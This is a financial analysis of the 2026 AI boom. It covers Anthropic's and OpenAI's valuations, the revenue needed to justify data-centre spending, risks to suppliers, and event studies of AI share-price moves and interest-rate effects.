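Before Anthropic's offering, Tully expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but the final offering was 980 million shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price. Estimates of Anthropic's value therefore varied by about $700 billion in under six weeks, while the company published only one new quarter of results.

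The offering covered only about 5% of the company. When few shares trade, the most enthusiastic buyers have more influence on the price, and sceptics may find it hard to borrow shares to sell short. Weber found poor returns on long-duration shares under those conditions.

OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that in September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion and still struggled to fill the round. Investors complained about how fast it was spending and how little it disclosed. The $1.25 trillion is therefore closer to an asking price than to a market price.

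The method Damodaran applied to Nvidia also works for Anthropic. Suppose its owners require a return of 10% a year, receive nothing for five years and then expect cash to grow 4% a year for ever. For a price of $2.2 trillion to be right, Anthropic must be worth about $3.5 trillion in five years and produce about $210 billion of free cash flow in the sixth. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as free cash, it needs about $530 billion of revenue that year, which is more than Nvidia takes in now and requires growth of 41% a year for six years. If it keeps only 25 cents, it needs about $840 billion and growth of 52% a year. Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter alone, so these rates are not absurd, but few companies have sustained such growth from so large a base.

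### How much revenue the equipment requires

A lab's profit is one test of the AI boom. Another is whether users of AI, taken together, pay enough to cover the cost of the equipment. If equipment costs I, lasts n years and must earn a return of r, the cash it has to produce each year is

Yearly cash = I × r/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

An owner who spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years needs about $26 billion a year, after running costs, to recover the money and earn a 10% return. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, the equipment needs to bring in about $53 billion a year.

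| Assumption changed | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $26 billion | $53 billion |
| Equipment lasts four years | $32 billion | $63 billion |
| Equipment lasts six years | $23 billion | $46 billion |
| Investors require 15% | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| 70% of revenue is left after running costs | $26 billion | $38 billion |

The five American companies that buy most of the chips will have spent about $1.55 trillion from 2023 to 2026. Some of that is for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If their $155 billion of spending in 2022 represents a normal year, the extra over the four years is about $930 billion. Under the formula, that extra spending requires about $490 billion of revenue a year. Buildings last longer than chips, and if 35% of the extra spending went on structures with a twenty-year life, the figure drops to about $400 billion.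 If 2027 spending matches the forecast of $1.09 trillion, the $490 billion requirement, which assumes that everything lasts five years, will double to nearly $1 trillion.

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year. Adding the rent they pay to cloud companies would count the same money twice, since the labs pay it out of what customers and investors have already given them. But the $118 billion leaves out much other AI income. Meta uses AI to sell advertising, Alphabet uses it in search, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to companies other than the labs. Outsiders can't tell exactly how much revenue these companies would lose without AI, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

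The two labs' combined revenue has also grown very quickly, from about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27 billion in the same quarter a year later. Two more doublings would bring it to $470 billion a year. Anyone who calls the present gap proof of a bubble has to explain why growth will stop well short of that. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is some evidence that growth might stop short.

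Published estimates of the required revenue differ widely, mostly because they measure slightly different things. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital took Nvidia's expected yearly sales of data-centre chips, $150 billion, and doubled them to cover the rest of a data centre's costs, such as buildings and energy. He doubled the result again so that the company using the computing power could earn a 50% gross margin. The same calculation with Nvidia's latest quarterly sales gives $1.7 trillion a year.

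The consultants Bain & Company estimated in September 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. Bain expected capital expenditure of about $500 billion a year and assumed that cloud companies can sustainably spend about a quarter of their revenue on it. The five American companies have already passed that level of spending.

In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts reached a much lower figure. They calculated that a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely. They compared this with charging every iPhone user about $35 a month.

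Cahn's rule requires one year's revenue to cover one year's purchases. That is reasonable for an industry of constant size, but it overstates the revenue needed early in a boom, when nearly all the equipment has years of service left. Bain's ratio comes from ordinary cloud businesses, which have many costs besides equipment. JPMorgan's figure looks too low for equipment that wears out. The bank expected total spending of roughly $5 trillion, and 10% of that is $500 billion a year, which would leave little for electricity or for replacing old chips. If spending stays at $500 billion a year for at least five years, the formula gives $1.3 trillion, which is between JPMorgan's estimate and Bain's.

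### Why the labs might keep their profits

Even if users pay enough in total, the labs may not keep much of the money. The evidence that they can comes mainly from Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that running models for customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier, while revenue rose about 1,300% to $16.3 billion. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 15 cents on running models for customers, down from nearly 90 cents.

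Total computing costs, including those for research, have also fallen relative to sales. At the end of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it was taking in more than two dollars.

Anthropic's customers have also been staying and spending more. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. Customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total, a net revenue retention of about 900%. A company that has built its software around one lab's agents would have to retest its work before switching, and Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

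If costs keep falling and large customers stay, research spending can grow more slowly than revenue and margins will widen. Even OpenAI's figures fit this pattern so far, since its losses are growing more slowly than its sales.

### Why competition might take them away

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave quickly, and many contracts let them reduce their use or quit with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own contracts for computing power include about $442 billion that it can't cancel unless a supplier breaks the agreement. Anthropic warned investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow.

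The past few months suggest that customers respond to the quality of each new model. OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter with new models and aggressive price cuts, then stalled after early testers criticised GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. High retention in a year when nearly every business increased its use of AI is weak evidence of what customers will do once their use stops growing.

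Competitors are also getting stronger. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model has been gaining market share since late November, and that early users liked Ergo, Amazon's first open model. Any company can download an open-weight model and run it on rented computers. Such a model limits what the labs can charge if it is good enough that customers won't pay much extra for a better one.

Falling prices have done little damage so far. Discounts and lower prices on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without these cuts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. But in a quarter when usage was flat, the same cuts would have reduced revenue by 5%.

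Training is a larger problem, because a lab has to keep doing it. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half, four times what it spent on serving customers. That figure probably includes some other research costs, since the company's whole computing bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would be extremely profitable for a few months, and then customers would move to better models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to do much of its research. Investors should therefore treat most of the training bill as a running cost rather than a one-time investment.

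Suppliers take a large share too. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud companies can charge a lab heavily when it needs computing power at short notice, as Anthropic found in the third quarter. Several cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, also sell competing models.

The suppliers' bargaining power will probably decline, however. The shortage that lets them charge so much will ease as they build more, and two customers with most of the large contracts can negotiate hard. Anthropic has also begun to develop its own infrastructure, which it expects to replace the expensive short-term capacity. But competing labs would also get cheaper computing, and they might use the savings to cut prices.

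### How users can gain while labs earn ordinary returns

The value of AI to its users is a poor guide to the labs' profits, as a simple example shows. Suppose businesses have a billion tasks a year that cost $100 each to do by hand. An AI model can do each task for $10 of computing power, and keeping the model up to date costs $4 billion a year. Both of the AI costs include the return that investors require, so a lab that makes no profit beyond these costs still earns an ordinary return.

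| Market | Price per task | Users save each year | Labs' extra profit each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab with no rival | $90 | $10 billion | $76 billion |
| Two equal labs that share the work | $18 | $82 billion | None |
| One lab whose model is worth $5 more per task than a free one | $15 | $85 billion | $1 billion |

AI creates more than $80 billion of value a year in each case. A single lab keeps most of it, but when labs compete, nearly all of it goes to users. The two equal labs may do even worse than the table shows. Once a lab has trained its model, another task costs it only $10, so each lab can gain by undercutting the other whenever the price is above $10. If the price falls to $10, neither recovers its training costs.

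The lab competing with a free model earns a profit only because it serves the whole market. Its advantage of $5 per task on a billion tasks brings in $5 billion, which covers the $4 billion training bill and leaves a profit of $1 billion. With half the market, it would lose $1.5 billion. A small lead in quality is therefore valuable only to a lab with very large sales, which may be why OpenAI has been willing to cut prices while losing money.

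The real market is less severe than this. Some customers will pay more for reliability, security or a familiar product, and labs sell to many kinds of customers at different prices.

### How a lab's failure would reach listed companies

The damage would spread mainly through contracts. AIStockWire counts roughly $300 billion for Oracle, all of it from OpenAI, and a similar total for Microsoft, $250 billion of it from OpenAI. Amazon has $248 billion from the two labs together. Bernstein's analyst Mark Moerdler estimates that OpenAI's disclosed agreements imply $614 billion of cumulative spending by 2030 and a peak of $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). That peak is more than three and a half times OpenAI's present annualized revenue.

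A contract that a customer can't cancel is still worth only what the customer can pay. Oracle said in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), but funding in place now doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will have enough revenue to keep paying in 2031.

If an AI lab failed, its supplier's loss would depend on whether the supplier could find another tenant and how much it had borrowed. For example, a data centre might have $100 billion of equipment that needs to generate $26 billion of cash a year. If the lab fails as soon as the equipment is ready, and a new tenant's rent leaves only half that cash, the equipment is worth $50 billion. A hyperscaler that paid from its own funds loses $50 billion, nearly twice Alphabet's profit in the third quarter. A specialist that borrowed $80 billion owes more than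 the equipment is worth, so its shareholders lose everything and its lenders lose $30 billion. Moerdler sees limited near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies, and more danger for specialists with expensive financing once computing power is no longer scarce.

Investors may not find these risks easily in company accounts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the thresholds for disclosing an important customer or transaction are based on one year's business or a single transaction. A contract that will dominate a supplier's sales in 2029 can therefore fall below the threshold in 2026. A lab's commitment to Nscale, a data-centre company, is 3,133 times Nscale's revenue for a year.

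Listed companies also own shares in the labs. *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI after signing a letter of intent for $100 billion. Losing all of it would cost Nvidia less than half of one quarter's profit and under 1% of its market value. Losing the chip orders that depend on OpenAI would hurt far more. Microsoft has more at stake as a shareholder. It held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025. Later funding rounds have probably reduced that share, but a 10% stake would be worth $125 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft's shares and its contract with the lab would both lose value.

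The cause of the failure would matter as much as its size. If OpenAI failed because its customers had moved to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing power and might take over its data centres. Oracle's shareholders could still lose heavily, while Nvidia's chip sales hardly changed. If OpenAI failed because customers would not pay much for any lab's models, no rival would take over the data centres, and Anthropic would struggle to meet its own commitments.

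## How share prices moved when these beliefs changed

Several times since January 2025, AI shares have moved sharply on days when investors had new reason to doubt that purchases of computing power would grow or that companies would keep their profits. If other news did not cause these moves, they show how easily such beliefs change.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share moved beyond what the rest of the market can explain. The researcher first uses several months of daily returns from before the news to estimate how the share usually moves with the market:

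Expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, usually close to zero, and β (beta) is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

On 4 December 2026, for example, AMD fell 8.0% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. If AMD's beta is 2, the market accounts for about three percentage points of the fall, and the abnormal return is about −5%. The researcher then compares this with how much AMD's abnormal returns usually vary. If their standard deviation is 3%, a move at least this large in either direction happens by chance on about one day in eleven. One such day proves little, so most event studies average over many events or companies.

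Subtracting the market's return works less well when the companies being studied are a large part of the market. AI-related companies make up nearly half of the S&P 500. If they all fell 3% on bad AI news and every other share stayed flat, the index would fall about 1.5%, and subtracting that would remove about half of the news's measured effect. Shares outside AI are therefore a better benchmark.

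The method cannot separate two pieces of news about the same company on the same day. It also does not show whether investors expected less cash or wanted a larger premium for risk, or whether their reaction was sensible. It measures only surprises, so it may miss news that investors already expected.

The best-known episodes probably exaggerate how strongly AI shares respond to news, because journalists usually start with a large price move and look for its cause. A fair test would start with a list of AI news and include the days when prices barely moved.

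### DeepSeek and cheaper computing

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on computing power for the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Within days, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded in the US. If good models needed so little computing power, labs might buy far fewer chips.

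On Monday 27 January, Nvidia fell 17% and lost nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Broadcom also fell 17%. Apple, which had spent little on AI data centres, rose 3%, and Meta, a large buyer of chips, rose 2%. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, so with a beta of 2 Nvidia's abnormal return was about −14%. Other news can't explain much of that fall. President Trump had threatened Colombia with tariffs over the weekend, but the two governments settled within hours, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose that Monday.

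Investors seem to have reacted only when the app became famous. When shares fell, R1 had been public for a week, and DeepSeek had published its cost figure in December. A study of the release day alone would have missed the fall.

Nvidia's shares rose 9% the next day, and by 20 February they were within 2% of their price before the fall. By then Alphabet had said it would spend about $75 billion on data centres and other assets in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. They went on to spend $91 billion and $132 billion. Cheaper computing did not reduce purchases that year, though investors could not have known this on 27 January.

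### Software shares and the Citrini report

In February 2026 investors worried that AI would take other companies' future profits. Shares in software and data providers fell broadly after Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The fall spread to private credit funds, which make loans outside the banking system and have lent heavily to software firms.

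Later that month the research firm Citrini published a scenario set in 2028, in which AI puts many well-paid office workers out of a job, they default on their mortgages, and share prices collapse. Millions of people viewed it. The S&P 500 fell on 23 February, as did IBM and the software company Datadog, while the supermarket chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose.

Those winners and losers fit the fear that AI will erode some companies' profits, since AI can't easily replace a supermarket. But investors also buy shares like Kroger's when they are nervous about almost anything, and tariff news came out the same day. Citrini had published a hypothetical story, with no new facts about any company's sales. Investors may have learned something from its argument, or feared that other investors would sell.

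A small change in what investors believe can make a software share fall a long way. If investors come to think there is a 0.4% chance each year that AI will end a company's business for good, the price of the company worth 25 times next year's cash, with a 9% required return and 5% growth, should fall by 10%. Next year's earnings forecast would hardly change, so steady forecasts do not show that the selling was foolish.

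Citadel published a rebuttal of Citrini's scenario within days, and economists kept arguing about it. By March there were early signs of stress in private credit portfolios with many software loans, but no general crisis. In July investors were moving money in the other direction, selling chip shares and buying software while the Dow reached a record (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*).

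### A study of many companies at once

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated each US company's exposure to generative AI, meaning how much of its employees' work the technology could do or assist with. They found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, companies with high exposure earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than those with low exposure.

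Investors in 2022 seem to have treated exposure to AI as good news on average, perhaps because a company that can automate its work has lower costs. In February 2026 they were more concerned that AI could replace the products a company sells. A software firm can be exposed in both ways, because it may save money on programmers while its customers may become able to write their own software.

Comparing many companies removes much of the luck that affects a single share, but all the returns in this study follow one event. On the afternoon of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled slower rises in interest rates, and technology shares jumped. If the exposed companies were also more sensitive to interest rates, his remarks may explain some of the difference in returns. The study also found wide variation within industries, so its average is a poor guide to any one company.

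### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that labs should slow the development of frontier models for safety reasons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk backed him. Their position was directly relevant to the belief that purchases of computing power would keep growing.

When markets opened on Monday, chipmakers fell and several of their largest customers rose. The morning prices come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Most closing prices come from 郑's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), and those for Intel and the chip index come from iNews24's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026).

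| Company or index | Monday morning | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Down more than 3% | −3.36% |
| AMD | Down 5% to 6% | −4.40% |
| Intel | Down 5% to 6% | −5.59% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Down almost 6% | −5.86% |
| Broadcom | | −4.77% |
| Amazon | Down about 1.6% | |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% | |
| Microsoft | Up 1.6% | |
| Alphabet | Up almost 2% | |

The Philadelphia index covers large chip companies traded in the US. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the communication services sector, which Alphabet and Meta dominate, ended the day up 2.79%, so the two companies' gains probably lasted until the close. The S&P 500 lost only 0.48%. Outside the US, ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories, fell 6% and SoftBank fell 13%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*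 (2026).

There was plenty of other bad news. Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel that morning, the ten-year Treasury yield touched 5%, and traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise that week at about 90%. Higher rates do more damage to shares whose value depends on cash flows far in the future. But they don't easily explain why Microsoft and Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell, since much of the value of all three depends on such cash flows.

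Oil prices eased during the afternoon and the broad market recovered some ground, as trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reported. But the chip index barely recovered. That points to a cause specific to chipmakers, and the call for a slowdown is the obvious candidate.

SoftBank's 13% fall is a less useful example because it may have had little to do with chips. Altman had also said that going public this year would be unwise, and OpenAI put off its share sale until 2027. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI would have been easier to sell once the shares were listed.

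Nvidia's shares had also been falling before Amodei's essay appeared. 郑 reports that they lost 8.32% over the five trading days to 14 September. Excluding Monday's fall, they lost about 5% over the previous four days. Several AI researchers had warned about safety in that period, so some investors may have anticipated the debate, or they may have been selling for unrelated reasons.

### Why hyperscalers might gain from slower progress

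Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. Hyperscalers will keep building to meet demand if AI keeps improving quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect the returns on what they already own. Luria compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which raised its cash flow while it kept using the warehouses it had.

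Suppose a hyperscaler generates $200 billion of cash a year from its operations and spends $210 billion on equipment, including $60 billion to replace what wears out. If it stops expanding, its free cash flow rises from −$10 billion to $140 billion, but its shareholders gain only if the cancelled equipment would have been worth less than it cost, or if the slowdown makes existing capacity more profitable. If the $150 billion of new equipment would have brought in cash worth $150 billion today, cancelling it leaves them no richer.

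The rise in hyperscaler shares has two possible explanations. Each company may be overspending for fear of losing customers to a rival, and would welcome a reason for everyone to stop. Or owners of existing data centres could charge higher rents if nobody built new ones. If overspending is the explanation, the rise counts against Wachter and Wachter's assumption that the largest buyers, taken together, are not destroying value.

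Luria's account also has gaps. Amazon's shares fell even though it is one of the largest builders. That may be because so much of its expected revenue comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Microsoft also has a very large contract with OpenAI, and its shares rose. Hyperscalers also can't stop building as freely as Luria suggests, because they have already signed more than $3 trillion of commitments.

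Dan Ives, a technology analyst, doubted that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up. On this view, Meta and Alphabet shares rose because their competitors might hold back, and both companies would still need chips. He also said that China was not slowing down, and that the Chinese lab Z.AI had raised $5 billion over the weekend.

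Luria doubted that the slowdown was real. No lab had announced a moratorium on training, and he thought either all of them would slow down or none would. The closest any lab came to a moratorium was in August, when OpenAI held back frontier training for two weeks, according to Yicai.

The size of Nvidia's fall suggests that most investors agreed with the doubters. If a real slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, a fall of 3.4% means that investors raised the probability of a slowdown by only about seven percentage points. Emmanuel Cau, head of European equity strategy at Barclays, said investors were asking whether capital expenditure would fall or grow more slowly for the sake of safety. The small fall is consistent with investors taking that possibility seriously but thinking it unlikely.

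The fall did not last. AMD was up 3.48% early on Tuesday, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). That left it about 1% below its price before the weekend. By 30 September the Nasdaq-100 index of large, mostly technology companies stood at about 30,600, roughly 4% above its level before Amodei's essay.

### Larger moves in November

Much larger swings followed in November, but their causes are harder to identify. On 5 November the chip index fell 12.25%, and the Nasdaq-100 lost $2.3 trillion in market value.

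*U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributed the fall to fears that the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. That doesn't fit the timing well, because shares had risen the day after the vote. Investors may have needed time to think about data centres, but *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* (Ehsan, 2026) noted that nobody had announced bad news on the day of the fall. Oil prices were also rising, and Nvidia had its own problems. The fall shows that chip shares can lose an eighth of their value in a day without a clear change in the evidence about AI.

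Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, apparently at President Trump's request (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The chip index rose 14.03% that day.

Nvidia's own shares account for little of that rise. The iShares Semiconductor ETF, which holds 34 chip companies, rose 13.6%. Nvidia makes up about 6% of the fund, so even a 30% jump in its shares would have added only about two percentage points. Huang's return hardly changes AMD's or Micron's future earnings, and a stronger Nvidia is a tougher competitor for AMD. Investors had probably become more willing to own chip shares in general.

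### The report on unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. The chip index fell 7.88% that day, losing 64% of Monday's gain.

The evidence connecting the fall to the Axios report is poor. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, described the fall in detail without mentioning the report, and treated it mainly as a reversal of the previous day's rally. Analog Devices, whose chips go mostly into industrial equipment and cars, fell 17% after forecasting a lower gross margin, while Nvidia, which depends far more on the labs, fell 5.86%.

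The report's implications for chip sales were also unclear. A lab that keeps its best model private loses the revenue from selling it, which would leave less money for computing power. But the lab may use that model heavily for its own research, which takes chips. The report showed that labs can build much stronger models than the ones they sell, so it gave investors little reason to think progress had stopped.

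Ehsan found only three cases since 1994, including this one, in which the chip index rose at least 10% in one day and fell at least 7% the next. The other two were in March 2020, during the pandemic crash, and April 2025, when Trump paused most of his new tariffs. Ehsan suggested that buyers were less committed this time because more of the gain disappeared than in April 2025, but so few cases are weak evidence for that.

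### The report on OpenAI's revenue

The case for linking the fall on 4 December to AI news is stronger, because the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing came out that day. The chip index fell 6.40%. Oracle, which depends heavily on its OpenAI contract, fell more than 7% to its lowest price in over three years.

Nvidia's late quarterly filing was the main piece of competing news. Nvidia's weight in the iShares fund is again too small to directly explain much of the fund's 6.59% loss, since Nvidia's own 7.81% fall accounted for only about half a percentage point. Weak employment figures also came out that day, showing that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000. But a fear of recession would normally have hurt many kinds of company, and most shares outside technology held up better. Several drug makers rose more than 2%, according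 to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股领跌美股市场* (2026).

Anthropic was down 2% in early trading after the report about OpenAI, while the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius were down more than 7% (中财网, *OpenAI收入未达标 AI芯片股集体重挫*, 2026). This pattern suggests that investors worried about total spending on AI, or about OpenAI's creditworthiness as a very large customer. If they had expected only that OpenAI's customers would move to a rival, Anthropic's shares should have risen and chip sales should have been safe. Anthropic's smaller fall may mean that they also expected it to win some of OpenAI's business.

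Even so, the fall was not exceptional for the time. It was at least the chip index's fifth daily move of more than 6% in a month. The index had risen 3.90% the day before and finished the week up 1.91%, according to *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026). A statistical test that compared the fall with the previous month's daily moves would probably not find it unusual, but a test based on a calmer period would.

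### How large a change of belief each fall implies

Duration gives a rough estimate of how much investors' beliefs would have had to change to justify these falls. The table's second and third columns use the company worth 25 times next year's cash. The last column uses the company whose cash grows 25% a year until year ten and 4% a year afterwards. Each of these columns shows a single change that would explain the whole fall by itself.

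| Fall | Cut in growth for ever | Added yearly risk that the cash ends | Earlier end to a ten-year boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 27 January 2025: 17% | 0.8 points | 0.7% | 15 months |
| Nvidia, 14 September 2026: 3.4% | 0.1 points | 0.1% | 3 months |
| Chip index, 5 November 2026: 12.3% | 0.6 points | 0.5% | 11 months |
| AMD, 4 December 2026: 8.0% | 0.3 points | 0.3% | 7 months |
| Chip index, 22 June to 4 December 2026: 36% | 2.3 points | 2.0% | 3 years |

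Most of the one-day changes in belief are small compared with anyone's uncertainty. No analyst can say with confidence whether a company will grow at 5.0% or 4.7% a year indefinitely, or whether a boom will last ten years or nine and a half. A reasonable investor could therefore have accepted 8% less for AMD shares on 4 December after learning only a little about the demand for AI. OpenAI's flat revenue is at least as informative about how long the boom will last.

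The results depend on the share's duration. For a share worth 12.5 times next year's cash, the cut in growth needed to explain a given fall is twice as large. Nvidia traded at about 12 times forecast earnings in November, so a one-day fall of 8% implies either a larger change in beliefs about the distant future or a cut to the next few years' earnings as well.

The figures also include the part of each fall that came from the general market. With a beta of 2, about one percentage point of Nvidia's 3.4% fall on 14 September came from the market, and the slowdown explains only the other 2.4 points. The changes in the table are therefore closer to upper limits than to best estimates, at least for the single-day falls.

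### Fragile beliefs or ordinary revision

Supporters of the duration argument can say that these episodes confirm it, because investors had so little direct evidence about the 2030s that an app, a hypothetical story and an essay could each move prices. Those who think investors were just revising their expectations as usual reply that shares in a young industry should move a lot when news arrives, and that prices soon recovered after DeepSeek and after Amodei's essay. They argue that if investors' confidence in AI were fragile, it would have collapsed by now.

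Quick recoveries are weaker evidence that investors revised their estimates sensibly than they seem. If investors correctly lower their estimate of a company's future cash, the price should stay lower until more news arrives, and that news is as likely to be bad as good. A price that falls and recovers within days, with no new information, must have been wrong at some point. The recovery after DeepSeek fits sensible revision fairly well, because the largest buyers announced bigger budgets in the following weeks. The rebound on 15 September fits less well, because little had changed since Monday except that President Trump had called the warnings a hoax.

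The recoveries have not lasted either. In mid-October, fears that the boom was unsustainable caused a week of selling, after which investors moved back into chip shares (Ruberry, 2026, *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings*). But chip shares still fell more than 10% in October and again in November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen that much in two consecutive months (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). By 4 December the chip index was 36% below its record of 22 June.

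Reported profits can't explain that decline, because S&P 500 companies' profits rose 31% in the third quarter. Interest rates explain little of its later part, because the ten-year Treasury yield barely changed, from 4.99% at the close on 14 September to 5.02% on 4 December, while Nvidia's market value fell from $5.08 trillion to about $3.6 trillion. Some of Nvidia's loss came from its own scandal, but the whole chip index has fallen, so investors have probably either become less confident about how long the boom will last or begun to want a larger premium for the risk.

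A change of that size is consistent with fragile beliefs, but a sensible investor might also have changed their view that much after six months of mounting debt at the hyperscalers and slower growth at OpenAI. Both explanations could be true, since a reasonable revision can still move prices a long way.

But news about the near future moves AI shares just as strongly. On 27 August, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow about 70% in the next financial year, and its shares rose 8.74%, adding $441.5 billion to its value. The gain was two and a half times what Nvidia lost on the Monday after Amodei's essay.

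## Interest rates and what bond prices say about AI

AI shares can fall sharply without anyone changing their mind about AI, because their prices also depend on the discount rate. For a company growing at 5% a year, a rise in the required return from 9% to 9.5% lowers the price by 11%, from 25 to about 22 times next year's cash flow.

AI may change interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so faster growth tends to push interest rates up. The success shareholders hope for could therefore reduce what distant profits are worth today. Government bond prices may also help test shareholders' beliefs, because a Treasury bond pays the same amount whether or not any AI company makes a profit.

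### When faster growth raises share prices

If AI raised the required return and the growth rate by one percentage point each, the constant-growth formula would give the same price. The table starts from the company worth 25 times next year's cash, on the assumption that AI permanently raises the whole economy's annual growth rate by one percentage point.

| Rise in interest rates | Rise in growth of the company's cash | Price per $1 of next year's cash | Change in price |
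|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 point | $28.6 | +14% |
| 1 point | 1 point | $25.0 | None |
| 2 points | 1 point | $20.0 | −20% |
| 2 points | 3 points | $33.3 | +33% |
| 1 point | None | $20.0 | −20% |

Faster growth raises interest rates by less when people are more willing to shift their spending from one year to another. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ. In the simplest models, one percentage point of extra growth raises interest rates by 1/σ points. The average share price therefore rises if σ is above one, because rates rise by less than growth, and falls if σ is below one.

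Economists disagree about which is true. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, note that macroeconomists often assume a value below one and finance researchers a value above one. They cite an estimate of 0.1, based on mortgage borrowers, which would mean ten points on interest rates for every point of growth. (One sentence in their draft states the rule the wrong way round, but the example that follows it is right.)

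However, AI companies differ from the average company. A chipmaker whose cash grows three percentage points faster gains a third in value even if interest rates rise by two percentage points. A company that gets nothing from AI loses a fifth of its value when rates rise by one percentage point.

Interest rates also change for reasons other than growth. In *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) separate three causes: expected growth, uncertainty, and "pure discounting", which covers changes in people's patience and forces such as an ageing population that saves more. Only pure discounting passes fully into share valuations. Greater uncertainty lowers interest rates because people buy safe bonds, but they also want a larger premium for holding shares. Gormsen and Lazarus attribute only 35% of the fall in US interest rates since 1990 to pure discounting, so most of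 that fall did little to raise share prices.

The AI boom may also raise interest rates because companies are borrowing so much to build data centres. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that technology companies had raised $250 billion of debt this year. Analysts thought this borrowing, along with inflation and expectations about the Federal Reserve, had helped push 30-year Treasury yields in May to their highest level since 2007. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) point out in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* that long-term company bonds are only part of the extra supply, because private lenders also swap floating-rate loans for fixed rates.

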